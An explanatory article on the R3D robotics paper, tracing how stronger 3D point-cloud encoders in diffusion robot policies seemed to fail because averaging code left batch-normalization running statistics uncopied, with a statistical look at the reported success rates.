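# R3D: Why Stronger 3D Encoders Appeared to Fail in Robot Policies

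## What is a 3D robot policy, and how does it learn?

A 3D robot policy is a trained network that takes a three-dimensional record of a robot's surroundings and outputs the robot's next movements. In *R3D*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out to explain why such policies had performed worse when researchers gave them stronger networks for reading that record. In the first version of the paper, published in April 2026, they blamed two common practices: batch normalization, a standard way of rescaling the numbers inside a network, and training without random changes to the data. In the revised version, they keep the finding about training data but trace the failures of batch normalization to a fault in widely copied code. With the fault repaired, batch normalization works about as well as its usual replacement.

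### Learning from demonstrations

Engineers traditionally worked out a robot's movements from a physical model of the arm and the things it touches. In imitation learning, a person instead demonstrates the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while software records what the robot senses and what the person makes it do at each moment. *Robot Learning* (Capuano, Pascal and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest form, behavioural cloning, as ordinary supervised learning. Given many recorded pairs of an observation o and an action a, training looks for the function f that minimises the average loss L(a, f(o)). The loss might be the squared distance between the predicted and recorded joint angles. This approach is practical because a half-trained network never controls a real arm, and nobody has to write a formula that scores the robot's behaviour.

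It also suffers from what Capuano and colleagues call compounding errors, which matter a good deal for R3D. An image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next, but a robot that misses by a centimetre changes its own next observation. That observation differs slightly from anything in the demonstrations, so the next prediction is a little worse, and the errors can grow until the gripper misses the object. One remedy, DAgger, has an expert supply new data during training, but the policies that R3D compares learn only from a fixed set of recordings. A modest defect in how the network processes its input can therefore make the whole task fail.

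Demonstrators also do the same task in different ways. One person goes round an obstacle on the left, another on the right, and both succeed. A network that minimises squared error tends to average the two and steer straight at the obstacle. Much of the design of modern policies, including the use of diffusion, is meant to address this problem.

### From depth camera to point cloud

A depth camera measures, for each pixel, how far away the surface at that pixel lies. Suppose the pixel in column u and row v has depth z. The surface point then sits at

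x = (u − c_x) · z / f_x,  y = (v − c_y) · z / f_y

in the camera's own coordinates, where f_x and f_y are the focal lengths in pixels and (c_x, c_y) is the centre of the image. A rotation and a shift, both known from calibration, carry the point into coordinates fixed to the base of the robot. The same sum for every pixel gives a point cloud, a set of points in space that records the surfaces in front of the camera.

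Raw point clouds are too large to use whole. On their real robot, Hong and colleagues merge the clouds from two cameras into one of roughly 200,000 to 400,000 points, remove the points outside a box around the workspace, and keep 8,192 of the rest. For the training data, they choose these by farthest point sampling, which starts from one point and repeatedly adds the remaining point farthest from those already chosen. A thin handle therefore keeps some points even when a broad surface next to it has many more. Each of the 8,192 points has six numbers, three for position and three for colour.

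The reason for going to this trouble is geometric. If a camera moves half a metre to the left, nearly every pixel of its image changes, but the points on a mug keep their coordinates in the robot's frame, provided someone has recalibrated the camera. In the first version of their paper, Hong and colleagues credited 3D policies with "inherent viewpoint invariance". In the revised version, they claim only reduced sensitivity to the camera's configuration. The weaker wording is right because a moved camera also records different surfaces, so part of the mug drops out of the point cloud and another part enters it.

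The other hope is that 3D policies will transfer to new robot bodies. Two different arms grasping the same handle must reach the same point in space, even though their joints turn differently to get there. This possibility motivates R3D, but its experiments do not transfer a policy from one robot to another.

A small test with a simulated arm suggests how 3D input can help. In *3D Diffusion Policy*, Ze, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained several policies to move a gripper to a target point, using only five demonstrations, and then tested them on 1,000 targets spread through the space. Their 3D policy reached 415 targets. Two image-based policies reached 285 and 327, and the targets they reached lay roughly in a plane. A third image-based policy reached none. This pattern is what one would expect if networks can't reliably infer depth from flat images, although five demonstrations of one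 very simple task prove little about harder tasks such as folding towels.

*PointMapPolicy* credits point clouds with detailed geometry and colour images with richer information about what the objects are. Ze and colleagues left colour out of their point clouds so that their policy would cope with objects that have a new appearance. Hong and colleagues keep colour because a robot needs it to put a blue block on a red one.

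### The encoder, and PointNet in particular

A 3D robot policy has two parts. The encoder turns the point cloud into numerical features, and the decoder turns those features and the robot's joint positions into a sequence of actions. The two usually train together on the demonstrations, so the encoder learns whatever features help predict the recorded movements.

The encoder faces an odd difficulty. An image is a grid, and each pixel has its place in it. A point cloud is only a set: shuffle the list of 1,024 points and the scene is the same, yet a network that reads the list from top to bottom would get a different input for each of the possible orderings. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, solved this in a way that is still in wide use. PointNet applies one small network, h, to every point separately, with the same weights each time, and gets a list of K features per point. (This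 K is the length of that list and has nothing to do with the K of diffusion below.) It then takes the largest value of each feature over all the points, and a further function γ processes the result:

f({x_1, …, x_n}) ≈ γ( max over i of h(x_i) ).

If three points have features (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5), taking the maximum of each feature gives (0.7, 0.9), whatever order the points arrive in. Deleting the third point would not change this output, because it supplies neither maximum. Qi and colleagues proved that, in general, a set of at most K "critical" points determines the output for the whole cloud. In their figures, these points roughly trace the object's skeleton. Because the output depends only on the critical points, PointNet is robust to a few missing or stray points.

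The drawback of the basic design is that it never compares a point with its neighbours before taking the maximum over the whole cloud. The maximum leaves a single summary of the scene, with no record of where each feature came from. Later encoders group neighbouring points and keep more of the layout. One would expect this to help a robot find a small handle, so people were surprised when it seemed not to.

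### Diffusion over actions

The decoder's central idea comes from *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which adapted a technique from image generation. A diffusion model for images starts from random noise and removes it little by little until a picture is left. *Diffusion Policy* generates movements the same way.

Write O_t for the observation at time t and a_t for the action sequence that begins at that time, say the next eight or sixteen positions of the arm. The policy starts with a sequence of pure random numbers, a_t^(K), and refines it over K steps. At each step a network ε_θ, the noise predictor, receives the observation, the current noisy sequence and the step number k, and estimates the noise in the sequence. The policy subtracts part of that estimate:

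a_t^(k−1) = α_k · ( a_t^(k) − γ_k · ε_θ(O_t, a_t^(k), k) ) + σ_k · z.

Here z is fresh random noise, and a fixed schedule sets α_k, γ_k and σ_k (γ_k is a step size, unrelated to PointNet's γ). After K steps, the sequence a_t^(0) is clean enough for the robot to execute. Because every step uses O_t, the same random start leads to different movements when the robot faces a mug than when it faces a drawer.

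Training the noise predictor is simpler than using it. Take a recorded action sequence a_t^(0), choose a step k at random, add noise ε of the strength that belongs to that step, and ask the network what was added. The loss is the squared error of its answer:

‖ ε − ε_θ(O_t, a_t^(0) + ε, k) ‖².

The random starts let the policy handle demonstrators who disagree about which way to go round an obstacle. Some starts lead to the left path and others to the right, and each run ends on one of them instead of halfway between. Chi and colleagues showed this with a robot that pushes a T-shaped block and can go round it either way. Their policy used both routes but kept to one within each attempt.

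Predicting a sequence of actions also helps, because a policy that chose a new action at every instant might keep switching between left and right. Diffusion Policy executes the first part of its planned sequence, takes a new observation and plans again. *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* (2026) lists predicting actions in chunks among the usual features of policy architectures.

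Running the network many times for each plan could be slow, but the encoder runs only once per observation. Chi and colleagues also used a sampling shortcut that let them train with 100 noise levels but use only 10 steps on the robot, which took about a tenth of a second. Across 15 tasks, they reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods. Their policy used ordinary camera images as input.

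3D Diffusion Policy, or DP3, keeps that decoder and replaces the images with a point cloud. Ze and colleagues take one depth image of 84 by 84 pixels, convert it to points, crop away the table and the ground, and thin the rest to 512 or 1,024 points. A small encoder in the manner of PointNet, with three layers, a maximum over the points and a final projection, compresses the scene into just 64 numbers. The decoder then denoises actions given those 64 numbers and the pose of the robot. (In practice DP3 predicts the clean actions directly and not the noise. The two amount to the same thing, because either one, together with the noisy sequence, gives the other.)

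DP3 succeeded in an average of 74.4% of trials across 72 simulated tasks, compared with 59.8% for the image-based Diffusion Policy. On four real tasks, with 40 demonstrations each, it reached 85%. The simulated results for both methods are somewhat inflated because Ze and colleagues tested each policy repeatedly during training and averaged its five best scores. They also reported that their small encoder beat larger and more modern ones, the result that R3D set out to explain.

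The code fault involves the interaction between normalization layers and the averaged copy of the network. Normalization layers keep the numbers passing through a network in a steady range, which makes training faster and more stable. The averaged copy is a second version of the network whose weights are a moving average of the trained ones. It controls the robot because averaging reduces the fluctuations from the last training steps.

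### RoboTwin 2.0, the main test bed

Most of the evidence in R3D comes from simulation, and most of that comes from *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for two-armed robots. Its 50 tasks include hitting a block with a hammer, putting a shoe in its place and lifting a pot with both hands. Programs, rather than people, generate the demonstrations. A language model writes code for the task, a simulator runs it ten times, a second model checks for errors, and the first model revises the code.

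Policies are tested in two settings. The Easy setting is a clean scene like those in the demonstrations. The Hard setting adds irrelevant objects on the table, random lighting and background textures, and changes of up to 3 centimetres in table height. In the standard protocol, a policy trains on 50 clean demonstrations per task and encounters the Hard conditions only during testing.

DP3 did best of the five policies that Chen and colleagues tried in the Easy setting, averaging 55.2% over the 50 tasks, against 28.0% for Diffusion Policy. In the Hard setting, its average fell to 5.0%. If DP3 ran there without colour, as its designers intended, the fall must come from the clutter and the table height, because lighting and textures don't move simulated points. Chen and colleagues caution that DP3 got its good Easy score with perfect point clouds from the simulator, with the background and tabletop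 removed exactly, which no real depth camera provides.

The official protocol calls for 100 trials per task in each setting. Hong and colleagues say they follow it on five chosen tasks per setting and give no separate trial count for simulation, so they presumably ran 100 trials per task. With 100 trials, a policy with a true success rate of 50% will usually score between 40% and 60%. When two policies near that level differ by less than about 14 points on a single task, chance alone could explain the gap. For an average over five tasks, the margin is about 6 points. Neither margin includes variation between training runs, which can make two copies of the same policy score differently.

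## Why did stronger 3D encoders seem to make robots worse?

The puzzle began with a side experiment in the DP3 paper. Ze and colleagues replaced DP3's small encoder with several better-known ones and compared them on six simulated tasks, with ten demonstrations per task. In three tasks, a many-jointed robot hand uses a hammer, opens a door or turns a pen. In the other three, a simple gripper assembles a part, takes one apart or pushes an object with a stick.

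The replacements came from research on recognising objects in point clouds. PointNet was the oldest. PointNet++ applies a small PointNet to each cluster of neighbouring points, then to clusters of clusters. PointNeXt is a modernised PointNet++, and Point Transformer combines the features of neighbouring points using attention, a learned weighting. Ze and colleagues also tried pretrained versions of PointNet++ and PointNeXt. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

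| Encoder | Hammer | Door | Pen | Assembly | Disassemble | Stick-push | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP3's own | 100 | 62 | 43 | 99 | 69 | 97 | 78.3 |
| PointNet | 46 | 34 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.7 |
| PointNet++ | 0 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| PointNeXt | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Point Transformer | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| PointNet++, pretrained | 5 | 19 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.8 |
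| PointNeXt, pretrained | 0 | 36 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.8 |

These scores are very low. The image-based Diffusion Policy averaged 40.7% on the same tasks, far above the policy that used point clouds and PointNet++. DP3's best-five scoring was also generous, because one decent checkpoint during training would have raised a score above zero. PointNeXt also failed when a real robot had to pick a cube out of clutter and put it in a bowl, a task that DP3's own encoder handled well.

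The three larger encoders without pretraining, PointNet++, PointNeXt and Point Transformer, succeeded only on the pen task. Almost any policy seems to succeed on that task occasionally. IBC, an older image-based method, got 9% on it but zero on the hammer and the door. The differences between the three encoders' averages therefore mean very little. All three failed outright, which is surprising for good encoders when a weaker one did better. If a larger network had merely overfitted ten demonstrations, it would probably do somewhat worse but still manage at least the easier tasks now and then.

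### Taking PointNet apart

Ze and colleagues looked for a cause, at least for PointNet, by changing it step by step until it resembled their own encoder. Two of the changes had little effect. One replaced convolutional layers with linear ones, which left the average at 15.7%, as it should, because the two compute the same thing when a network handles each point separately. The other reduced the features per point from 1,024 to 256.

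The other two changes concerned batch normalization and the T-Net, a small subnetwork that predicts a transformation of the input, such as a rotation, and applies it before the rest of PointNet runs. With linear layers and 256 features, the averages over the six tasks were:

| | With batch normalization | Without batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| With T-Net | 18.2% | 26.8% |
| Without T-Net | 19.8% | 72.3% |

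Ze and colleagues named the T-Net and batch normalization as the main obstacles. Removing either one alone gained at most 9 points, and removing both gained 54. The T-Net rotates the scene into a standard pose, which they plausibly argued the policy doesn't need because their camera doesn't move. They didn't explain why batch normalization hurt performance.

The 26.8% result is puzzling if batch normalization was the real problem. The T-Net in the standard PointNet may explain it, because it has its own batch normalization layers. If Ze and colleagues removed the layers from the main network but left those in the T-Net, the problem would have remained in a configuration that seemed to be free of it.

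Layer normalization mattered less than later accounts suggest. DP3's encoder uses it, but the policy still averaged 73.0% without it, compared with 78.3% with it. A small encoder could work with layer normalization or no normalization, but not with batch normalization.

This should have cast doubt on the comparison of encoders. PointNet++, PointNeXt and Point Transformer all use batch normalization by default, and DP3's encoder doesn't. The experiment therefore changed the type of normalization along with the encoder's size and design, so it could not separate their effects. Ze and colleagues did not try removing batch normalization from the larger encoders, and left the reason for those failures to future work.

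### A second team finds the same pattern

Later that year, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) did try the removal on a larger encoder, in *Hierarchical Diffusion Policy*. Their policy first predicts where the robot should touch an object, then uses an extension of Diffusion Policy to plan the movement towards that contact. They tested encoders on two simulated tasks, tilting an object and fitting a square nut over a peg, with 50 demonstrations per task and 150 trials per result.

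With batch normalization, PointNet succeeded in 2% and 6% of trials at its best checkpoints, and PointNet++ never succeeded. Without batch normalization, PointNet reached 84% and 72%, and PointNet++ reached 72% and 68%. A version with no 3D encoder succeeded in 66% and 78% of trials, so the standard encoders, with batch normalization, had performed much worse than no encoder.

Wang and colleagues' "PointNet without batch normalization" presumably kept the T-Net, since they list removing PointNet's transformations as a separate change for their own encoder. It still worked well, which fits the suspicion that the T-Net's own normalization layers caused the harm in the DP3 experiment, though the two teams used different tasks and policies.

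Unlike the other researchers discussed here, Wang and colleagues argued that the collapse happened because normalization removes information about an object's size, which the robot needs to grasp it. This is plausible in principle, because rescaling can blur absolute distances. But it is hard to see why losing size information would reduce a policy's success rate to zero when a policy without any 3D encoder succeeds most of the time. They also suggested that normalization interferes with the network's use of its other inputs, but this describes the result more than it explains it.

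PointNet++ could learn both tasks once a single kind of layer, batch normalization, was removed. But it still trailed plain PointNet on both, and it took six times the share of computing time, so these results don't show that larger encoders are better.

Older evidence pointed the same way. *Learning Generalizable Manipulation Policies with Object-Centric 3D Representations* (2023) presented GROOT, an imitation-learning policy that used PointNet++ before DP3 existed. When the robot had to put a moka pot on a stove, PointNet++ succeeded in 80% of trials and Point Transformer in 67.5%, though both were among the encoders that scored almost nothing inside DP3.

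### Small encoders become the habit

Ze and colleagues concluded only that a simple, well-designed encoder could beat larger pretrained ones, in line with an earlier finding about image-based control. They listed the best 3D representation for control as an open question. Because of this result, most people who built on DP3 kept their encoders small.

*Canonical Policy* (2025), for example, cites DP3's comparison to justify choosing a simple multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, and adds shortcut connections between its layers.

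Ze also led the work on iDP3, a version of DP3 for humanoid robots. In *Generalizable Humanoid Manipulation with 3D Diffusion Policies*, Ze, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced the original encoder with a small convolutional one that combines features from several of its layers. The robot grasped a cup and moved it aside in 75 of 139 attempts (54%) with the new encoder and 58 of 127 (46%) with the old one, a difference that could be due to chance. An image-based policy with a pretrained encoder did better than both in the training scene, succeeding in 99 of 147 attempts (67%). Ze, Chen and colleagues attributed this to pretraining and noted that robotics had no comparable pretrained 3D models.

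*ManiFlow* (2025) also kept DP3's encoder, but dropped the step that takes the maximum over all points, so the decoder receives features for each point. Most of the new design was in the decoder. In its appendix, *ManiFlow* acknowledges that the light encoder may fall short in complex everyday scenes and suggests pretrained 3D models as a future improvement, citing among others Uni3D, the encoder that Hong and colleagues later chose for their test.

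*Uni3D* (2023) scales a plain transformer, of the kind used for images, to as many as one billion parameters. The model learned to match the features of about a million 3D point clouds with those of related images and text. This makes it a reasonable encoder for testing whether size and pretraining help robots.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already put a large 3D encoder into a robot policy in *FP3*. They used a Uni3D encoder with 300 million parameters in a policy with 1.3 billion, trained it on 60,000 robot demonstrations, and then fine-tuned it on 80 more per task. It succeeded in over 90% of trials in familiar surroundings, where DP3 mostly stayed below 50%. This is good evidence that a policy can work with a large 3D encoder, but it doesn't show how much the encoder contributed, because Yang and colleagues also changed the decoder and added a huge amount of data. Without training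 on the 60,000 demonstrations, the same network scored close to zero in unfamiliar places.

### The April 2026 experiment

By 2026, there were two published hints that batch normalization was at fault, and one large policy that, for unclear reasons, didn't have the problem. But no test had changed the encoder and the normalization separately. Zhengdong Hong, Shenrui Wu and Haozhe Cui, with eight colleagues at Zhejiang University and ShanghaiTech University, ran such a test for the first version of R3D.

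R3D tested DP3 with either PointNet or Uni3D as the encoder, each with either batch normalization or layer normalization. Uni3D is mostly a transformer, and standard transformer blocks already use layer normalization, so changing the normalization presumably affected only the small network that turns groups of points into the transformer's inputs.

The tests used three tasks from the clean setting of RoboTwin 2.0. In one, the robot picks up a hammer and hits a block. In another it moves a playing card away. The third involves a shoe, and *RoboTwin* (2025), which introduced an earlier form of the benchmark, specifies that the robot must set it down in a blue area with the toe pointing left, and that the shoes in the test differ from those in the demonstrations. Hong and colleagues reported these success rates, in per cent:

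| Encoder and normalization | Beat hammer | Move card | Place shoe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, batch | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Uni3D, batch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| PointNet, layer | 79 | 57 | 43 | 59.6 |
| Uni3D, layer | 86 | 60 | 48 | 64.7 |

R3D introduces the table on its project page with the claim that replacing PointNet with a stronger Uni3D encoder "causes severe performance degradation". But with batch normalization, performance falls only from 1% to 0%.

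PointNet's 1% is an average of 3% on one task and zero on the other two. If Hong and colleagues ran the benchmark's usual 100 trials per task, PointNet succeeded 3 times in 300 and Uni3D never did. If two equally bad policies had three successes between them, all three would go to the same policy a quarter of the time. The difference is therefore little evidence that Uni3D is worse than PointNet, and even a real difference of this size would hardly matter, since both policies almost always fail.

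More generally, when a policy fails for some other reason, you can't tell from its score how good the encoder is. The same objection applies to the near-zero scores in the DP3 paper. The literature did contain a real paradox, because good encoders produced terrible robot policies. But in these two rows, two encoders of very different size fail alike, which isn't evidence that performance falls as the encoder grows.

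The comparison down the columns is much more informative. Replacing batch normalization raised PointNet's average by nearly 59 points and Uni3D's by nearly 65, far more than chance in the trials could explain. The failure occurred only with batch normalization.

With layer normalization, Uni3D beat PointNet on all three tasks, by an average of 5 points. Hong and colleagues called it "significantly better", but with 100 trials per task, chance alone could produce an average gap of about 7 points. In their main comparison, DP3 with its original encoder, a small PointNet with layer normalization, scored 72%, 68% and 58% on the same tasks. Its average of 66.0% is slightly higher than Uni3D's. The experiment showed that a large encoder could work in DP3, but not whether it was worth using instead of a small one.

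### The first diagnosis

Besides batch normalization, the first version blamed the lack of data augmentation, which makes random changes to the training data. Ze and colleagues had left augmentation out of DP3 to show that point clouds could generalise without it, and they noted that strong augmentation can interfere with learning. Hong and colleagues found that without augmentation, success rates fell as training went on, a common sign of overfitting.

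Overfitting may well be a problem, but it is separate from the collapse. Replacing the normalization layer ended the collapse without any new augmentation. DP3 had trained without any augmentation and reached 66% on the three tasks. A policy that overfits may lose some of its success rate late in training, but it doesn't usually score zero on a task where an otherwise identical policy, trained on the same recordings, scores 86%.

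Hong and colleagues blamed the collapse on how batch normalization estimates its statistics. During training, the layer rescales each feature using the mean and spread of the current batch, the handful of examples the network processes together. They argued that because robot data vary a great deal and imitation learning typically uses small batches, these estimates would fluctuate from batch to batch and make training unstable.

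This can happen, but it fits the experiment poorly. The error in a batch mean shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. With 4 independent examples it is half of the feature's spread, and with 256 it is a sixteenth. Hong and colleagues report a batch size of 256 for DP3 on RoboTwin, and each example contributes up to 1,024 points to the statistics of any layer that handles points one by one. Noise at that level might reduce a policy's accuracy somewhat, but it would not normally make the policy fail every attempt to hit a block with a hammer. In the revised version, Hong and colleagues dropped this explanation in favour of the code fault.

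## Why did policies with batch normalization fail almost every time?

The policies failed because the averaged copy that controlled the robot was missing numbers that batch normalization layers store outside their weights. The code that updated the copy transferred only the weights. Hong and colleagues give this explanation in the revised version of their paper, posted later in 2026. After they fixed the code, the policies' success rates rose from 1% to 55% and from 0% to 62%.

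### What the two layers compute

Consider one feature inside the encoder, and let x_1, …, x_m be the values it takes over a training batch. In a layer that handles points one at a time, every point of every example contributes a value, so m can run to hundreds of thousands. Batch normalization computes the mean and variance of these values,

μ_B = (1/m) · Σ x_i,  v_B = (1/m) · Σ (x_i − μ_B)²,

and uses them to rescale each one:

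y_i = g · (x_i − μ_B) / √(v_B + ε) + b.

The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero. The scale g and the shift b are learned weights. If g is 1 and b is 0, the feature leaves the layer with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

A robot at work has no batch, only the scene in front of it. The layer prepares for this during training by keeping a stored mean μ and a stored variance v, which it moves a little towards each new batch:

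μ ← (1 − ρ) · μ + ρ · μ_B,  v ← (1 − ρ) · v + ρ · v_B.

Hong and colleagues wrote their policies in PyTorch, a software library that overwrites these two values in place as each batch passes through. The values start at 0 and 1, and ρ is normally 0.1, so after 50 batches the starting values make up about half a percent of the stored ones. Switching the network from training mode to evaluation mode makes the layer stop updating μ and v and use them in the formula instead of μ_B and v_B.

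Layer normalization does the same arithmetic across the features of one example instead of across the batch. If a single example (or a single point) has features x_1, …, x_d with mean μ_x and variance v_x, the layer outputs

y_j = g_j · (x_j − μ_x) / √(v_x + ε) + b_j.

Layer normalization turns features of 2, 4, 6 and 8, which have a mean of 5 and a variance of 5, into roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The result doesn't depend on the rest of the batch and is the same in training and evaluation, so the layer doesn't need to store a running mean or variance. The same is true of group normalization, which normalizes several groups of features separately, and RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the features without subtracting their mean.

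### What the copying code leaves out

Call the network that learns from the demonstrations the online network, and write θ for its weights. After each training step, the code updates the weights θ′ of the averaged copy:

θ′ ← d · θ′ + (1 − d) · θ.

With d = 0.999, the copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the online network at each step, so it reflects roughly the last thousand steps. Such a long memory would hold the copy back early in training, when the weights change quickly. Diffusion Policy's code therefore raises d gradually, according to

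d = 1 − (1 + n)^(−p),

where n counts the training steps. An experiment file that Columbia University hosts for Diffusion Policy sets p to 0.75 and caps d at 0.9999. By step 100, d is about 0.97 and the copy averages over some 30 steps. By step 10,000 it has reached 0.999. At the very start d is zero, and the copy simply takes over the online weights.

PyTorch sorts the numbers in a network into parameters, which training adjusts to reduce the loss, and buffers, which are stored in the network but not adjusted in this way. In a batch normalization layer, g and b are parameters, while the stored mean, the stored variance and a count of the batches processed are buffers.

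The robotics company D-Robotics hosts a copy of the averaging code from RDT, a large diffusion policy for two-armed robots, with a comment that credits Diffusion Policy as its origin. Leaving out a branch for frozen weights, its central loop works like this:

```
for each layer:
    for each parameter of the layer:
        if the layer is a batch normalization layer:
            copy the online value exactly
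        otherwise:
            new value = d × old value + (1 − d) × online value
```

The loop goes through parameters only, so it never reaches the buffers. The code does treat batch normalization layers as a special case, exempting g and b from averaging, which may well reassure a programmer who skims it. But g and b are meant to act on a feature that the layer has already centred and scaled, and the mean and variance needed for that step are in the buffers, so they aren't copied.

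The copy can't compute these statistics either, because the same code puts it into evaluation mode, in which a batch normalization layer uses its stored statistics without updating them. If the copy began as a duplicate of an untrained network, its stored mean is still 0 and its stored variance still 1 after thousands of epochs, even though all the weights have changed.

### How stale statistics ruin a policy

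Suppose a feature has a mean of 4 and a variance of 4 over the demonstrations, so its standard deviation is 2. With g = 1 and b = 0, the online network turns a value of 6 into (6 − 4)/2 = 1. The averaged copy turns it into (6 − 0)/1 = 6. It also leaves 4 and 2 unchanged, though they should become 0 and −1.

Many encoders then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the online network, the three values become 1, 0 and 0, so the feature is active (nonzero) only when it exceeds its mean. In the copy, they become 6, 4 and 2. If the feature follows a bell curve, it is active for about half of all inputs in the online network and for nearly all of them in the copy. The later layers learned to rely on whether the feature is active, but on the robot it almost always is.

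Further layers make the error larger. For example, the next layer could add up four such independent features and normalize the sum. When all four have the value 6, the online network adds four ones and gets 4. Over the whole training set, this sum has a mean of about 1.6 and a standard deviation of about 1.2, so normalization turns the 4 into roughly 2. The copy adds four sixes and gets 24, which its own normalization layer leaves unchanged. The copy's value is therefore 6 times too large after one layer and about 12 times too large after two. In a real network, some features would instead be too small, because a stored variance of 1 is too high for a feature that hardly varies. The features' relative sizes would therefore also be wrong, and no single correction at the end could fix them.

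Batch normalization also means that the loss barely constrains the size of the weights feeding into it. If training doubles all of those weights, the feature's mean and standard deviation double too, so the online network's output barely changes. But the averaged copy, which moves the arm, uses fixed statistics, so doubling its weights doubles its output and can seriously harm its performance.

Training can't compensate for any of this because the loss comes from the online network, which normalizes with the current batch's statistics. That network may predict the demonstrated actions very well, but the robot runs a different function with nearly the same weights.

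The damage then builds up over an episode. Suppose a task takes 20 successive plans, and a single bad one makes the robot fail. If each plan is adequate 99% of the time, the robot succeeds in 82% of its attempts. At 90% it succeeds in 12%, and at 80% in about 1%. Real robots sometimes recover, and successive errors aren't independent, but this simplified calculation illustrates how a policy's success rate can fall to nearly zero even when most of its plans are adequate.

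Stale statistics would also explain why the policy in Wang and colleagues' *Hierarchical Diffusion Policy* did far worse with a batch-normalized encoder than with no 3D encoder. A policy trained with good 3D features learns to rely on them, so distorted features on the robot would make it act wrongly, while a policy trained without 3D features learns to use its other inputs. Their planner extends Diffusion Policy, so it could easily have inherited the averaging code, but nobody has rerun their experiment with the repair.

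### The repair and the corrected comparison

Hong and colleagues keep the moving average of the weights, and after each update their code also copies the stored mean, the stored variance and the batch counter from the online network to the averaged copy. The counter isn't in the formula that rescales the features, but under one optional setting PyTorch uses it to weight all past batches equally in the stored mean and variance.

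They copy the statistics instead of averaging them, which is sensible because μ and v are already moving averages. The result is still an approximation. The copied values describe the features that the online weights produce, and the averaged weights produce slightly different ones. A more exact method is to finish the averaging, reset the statistics and pass training data through the copy to compute them afresh. An image-generation library from the chip maker NVIDIA has functions for resetting and recalibrating them, as NVIDIA's *Source code for imaginaire.utils.model_average* (2021) shows. In R3D the simpler repair seems to have been enough, judging by the average success rates after the correction, in per cent:

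| Encoder | Batch normalization | Layer normalization | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 55.3 | 57.6 | 2.3 |
| Uni3D | 62.0 | 64.7 | 2.7 |
| PointSAM | 64.7 | 69.3 | 4.6 |

Hong and colleagues based their policy on PointSAM, the encoder of a model that divides 3D scenes into objects and parts. The averages in the first version seem to come from three tasks with 100 trials each. If these averages do too, the margin for chance is again about 7 points.

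None of the gaps between batch and layer normalization comes close to that. All three favour layer normalization, but they would point the same way a quarter of the time even if the two were equally good. Pooling the three encoders gives layer normalization a lead of 3.2 points, which is within the margin of about 4. Layer normalization may have a small real advantage, but the experiment is too small to detect it.

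Comparing the two versions of the paper gives another hint of how much these results vary. Both give 64.7% for Uni3D with layer normalization, but for PointNet with layer normalization, the first version gives 59.6% and the revised one 57.6%. Layer normalization stores no statistics, so it should be immune to the fault, and the repair can't explain the difference. This unexplained two-point change is almost as large as the gap between the two kinds of normalization.

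Some differences between encoders are larger. PointSAM beats PointNet by 9.4 points with batch normalization and by 11.7 with layer normalization, and both leads exceed the margin. Uni3D's leads over PointNet, 6.7 and 7.1 points, are about equal to the margin, but when the two columns are pooled, chance in the trials is unlikely to explain the difference. The gap between Uni3D and PointSAM is within the margin in both columns. These margins also leave out differences between training runs.

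No such caution is necessary about the repair itself, which raised both PointNet and Uni3D by more than 50 points.

### Why small batches were the wrong explanation

In the first version, Hong and colleagues wrongly blamed the collapse on batches too small and too varied to give reliable statistics. They could not have distinguished this from a copying fault with their experiment at the time. Replacing batch normalization with layer normalization ended the collapse, but it removes both the noisy batch statistics and the stored statistics, so it would have worked under either explanation.

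The repair distinguishes between the explanations because it does not change training. The online network still processes the same data in batches of the same size and normalizes with each batch's mean and variance. Only the averaged copy changes, and after the repair it completes more than half of its tasks. If noisy batches had ruined training, both networks would have bad weights, and copying a few stored numbers into the averaged copy would not have produced that result.

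Stale statistics also cause a much larger error than noise in the batch mean. In the worked example, the value of 6 should normalize to exactly 1, but with stale statistics it stays at 6. With DP3's batches of 256, noise in the batch mean would typically give a result between about 0.94 and 1.06. Robot data aren't independent, since neighbouring moments of a demonstration look much alike. But even if a batch held no more information than 50 separate examples, one for each demonstration, the result would usually lie between 0.86 and 1.14.

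Noisy batches may still reduce batch normalization's accuracy slightly, and could explain some of the 2 to 5 points by which it trails, if that gap is real. They would matter more with batches of four or eight. But small batches don't explain why policies never succeed, and Hong and colleagues were right to withdraw that explanation.

Layer normalization is still the safer default for a new policy because it has no stored statistics to lose. But a researcher who wants to use an existing encoder with batch normalization no longer has to rebuild it. This matters most for pretrained encoders, whose weights have adapted to their normalization layers and may work badly with different ones.

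### Were DP3's large encoders victims of the same fault?

The corrected comparison doesn't include PointNet++, PointNeXt or Point Transformer, which scored close to zero when Ze and colleagues used them in DP3. The same fault probably explains those failures too, although this is an inference. All three encoders use batch normalization by default, DP3 builds on Diffusion Policy, and the failures look the same.

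The fault also fits Ze and colleagues' finding that PointNet improved only modestly when they removed batch normalization but kept the T-Net. If the T-Net still had its own batch normalization layers, the averaged copy would calculate the T-Net's transformation from stale statistics. The main network would then receive wrongly transformed points, even though it no longer used batch normalization itself. If small batches were the problem, one would expect removing most of the batch normalization to help more than it did.

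PointNet++ and PointNeXt also did slightly better with pretraining than without, which may support this explanation. An averaged copy that starts from a pretrained encoder inherits the statistics of the pretraining data instead of the default mean of 0 and variance of 1. Those statistics would still be wrong for a robot's table, but probably closer. However, pretrained features might simply be better, and the scores are too low for the difference to be strong evidence.

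The evidence for PointNet++ is more direct, because Wang and colleagues made it work by removing batch normalization. PointNeXt has no comparable test. Even with the fault fixed, all three might perform worse than DP3's small encoder when trained on ten demonstrations per task, because a large network can overfit so little data.

### How the fault stayed hidden

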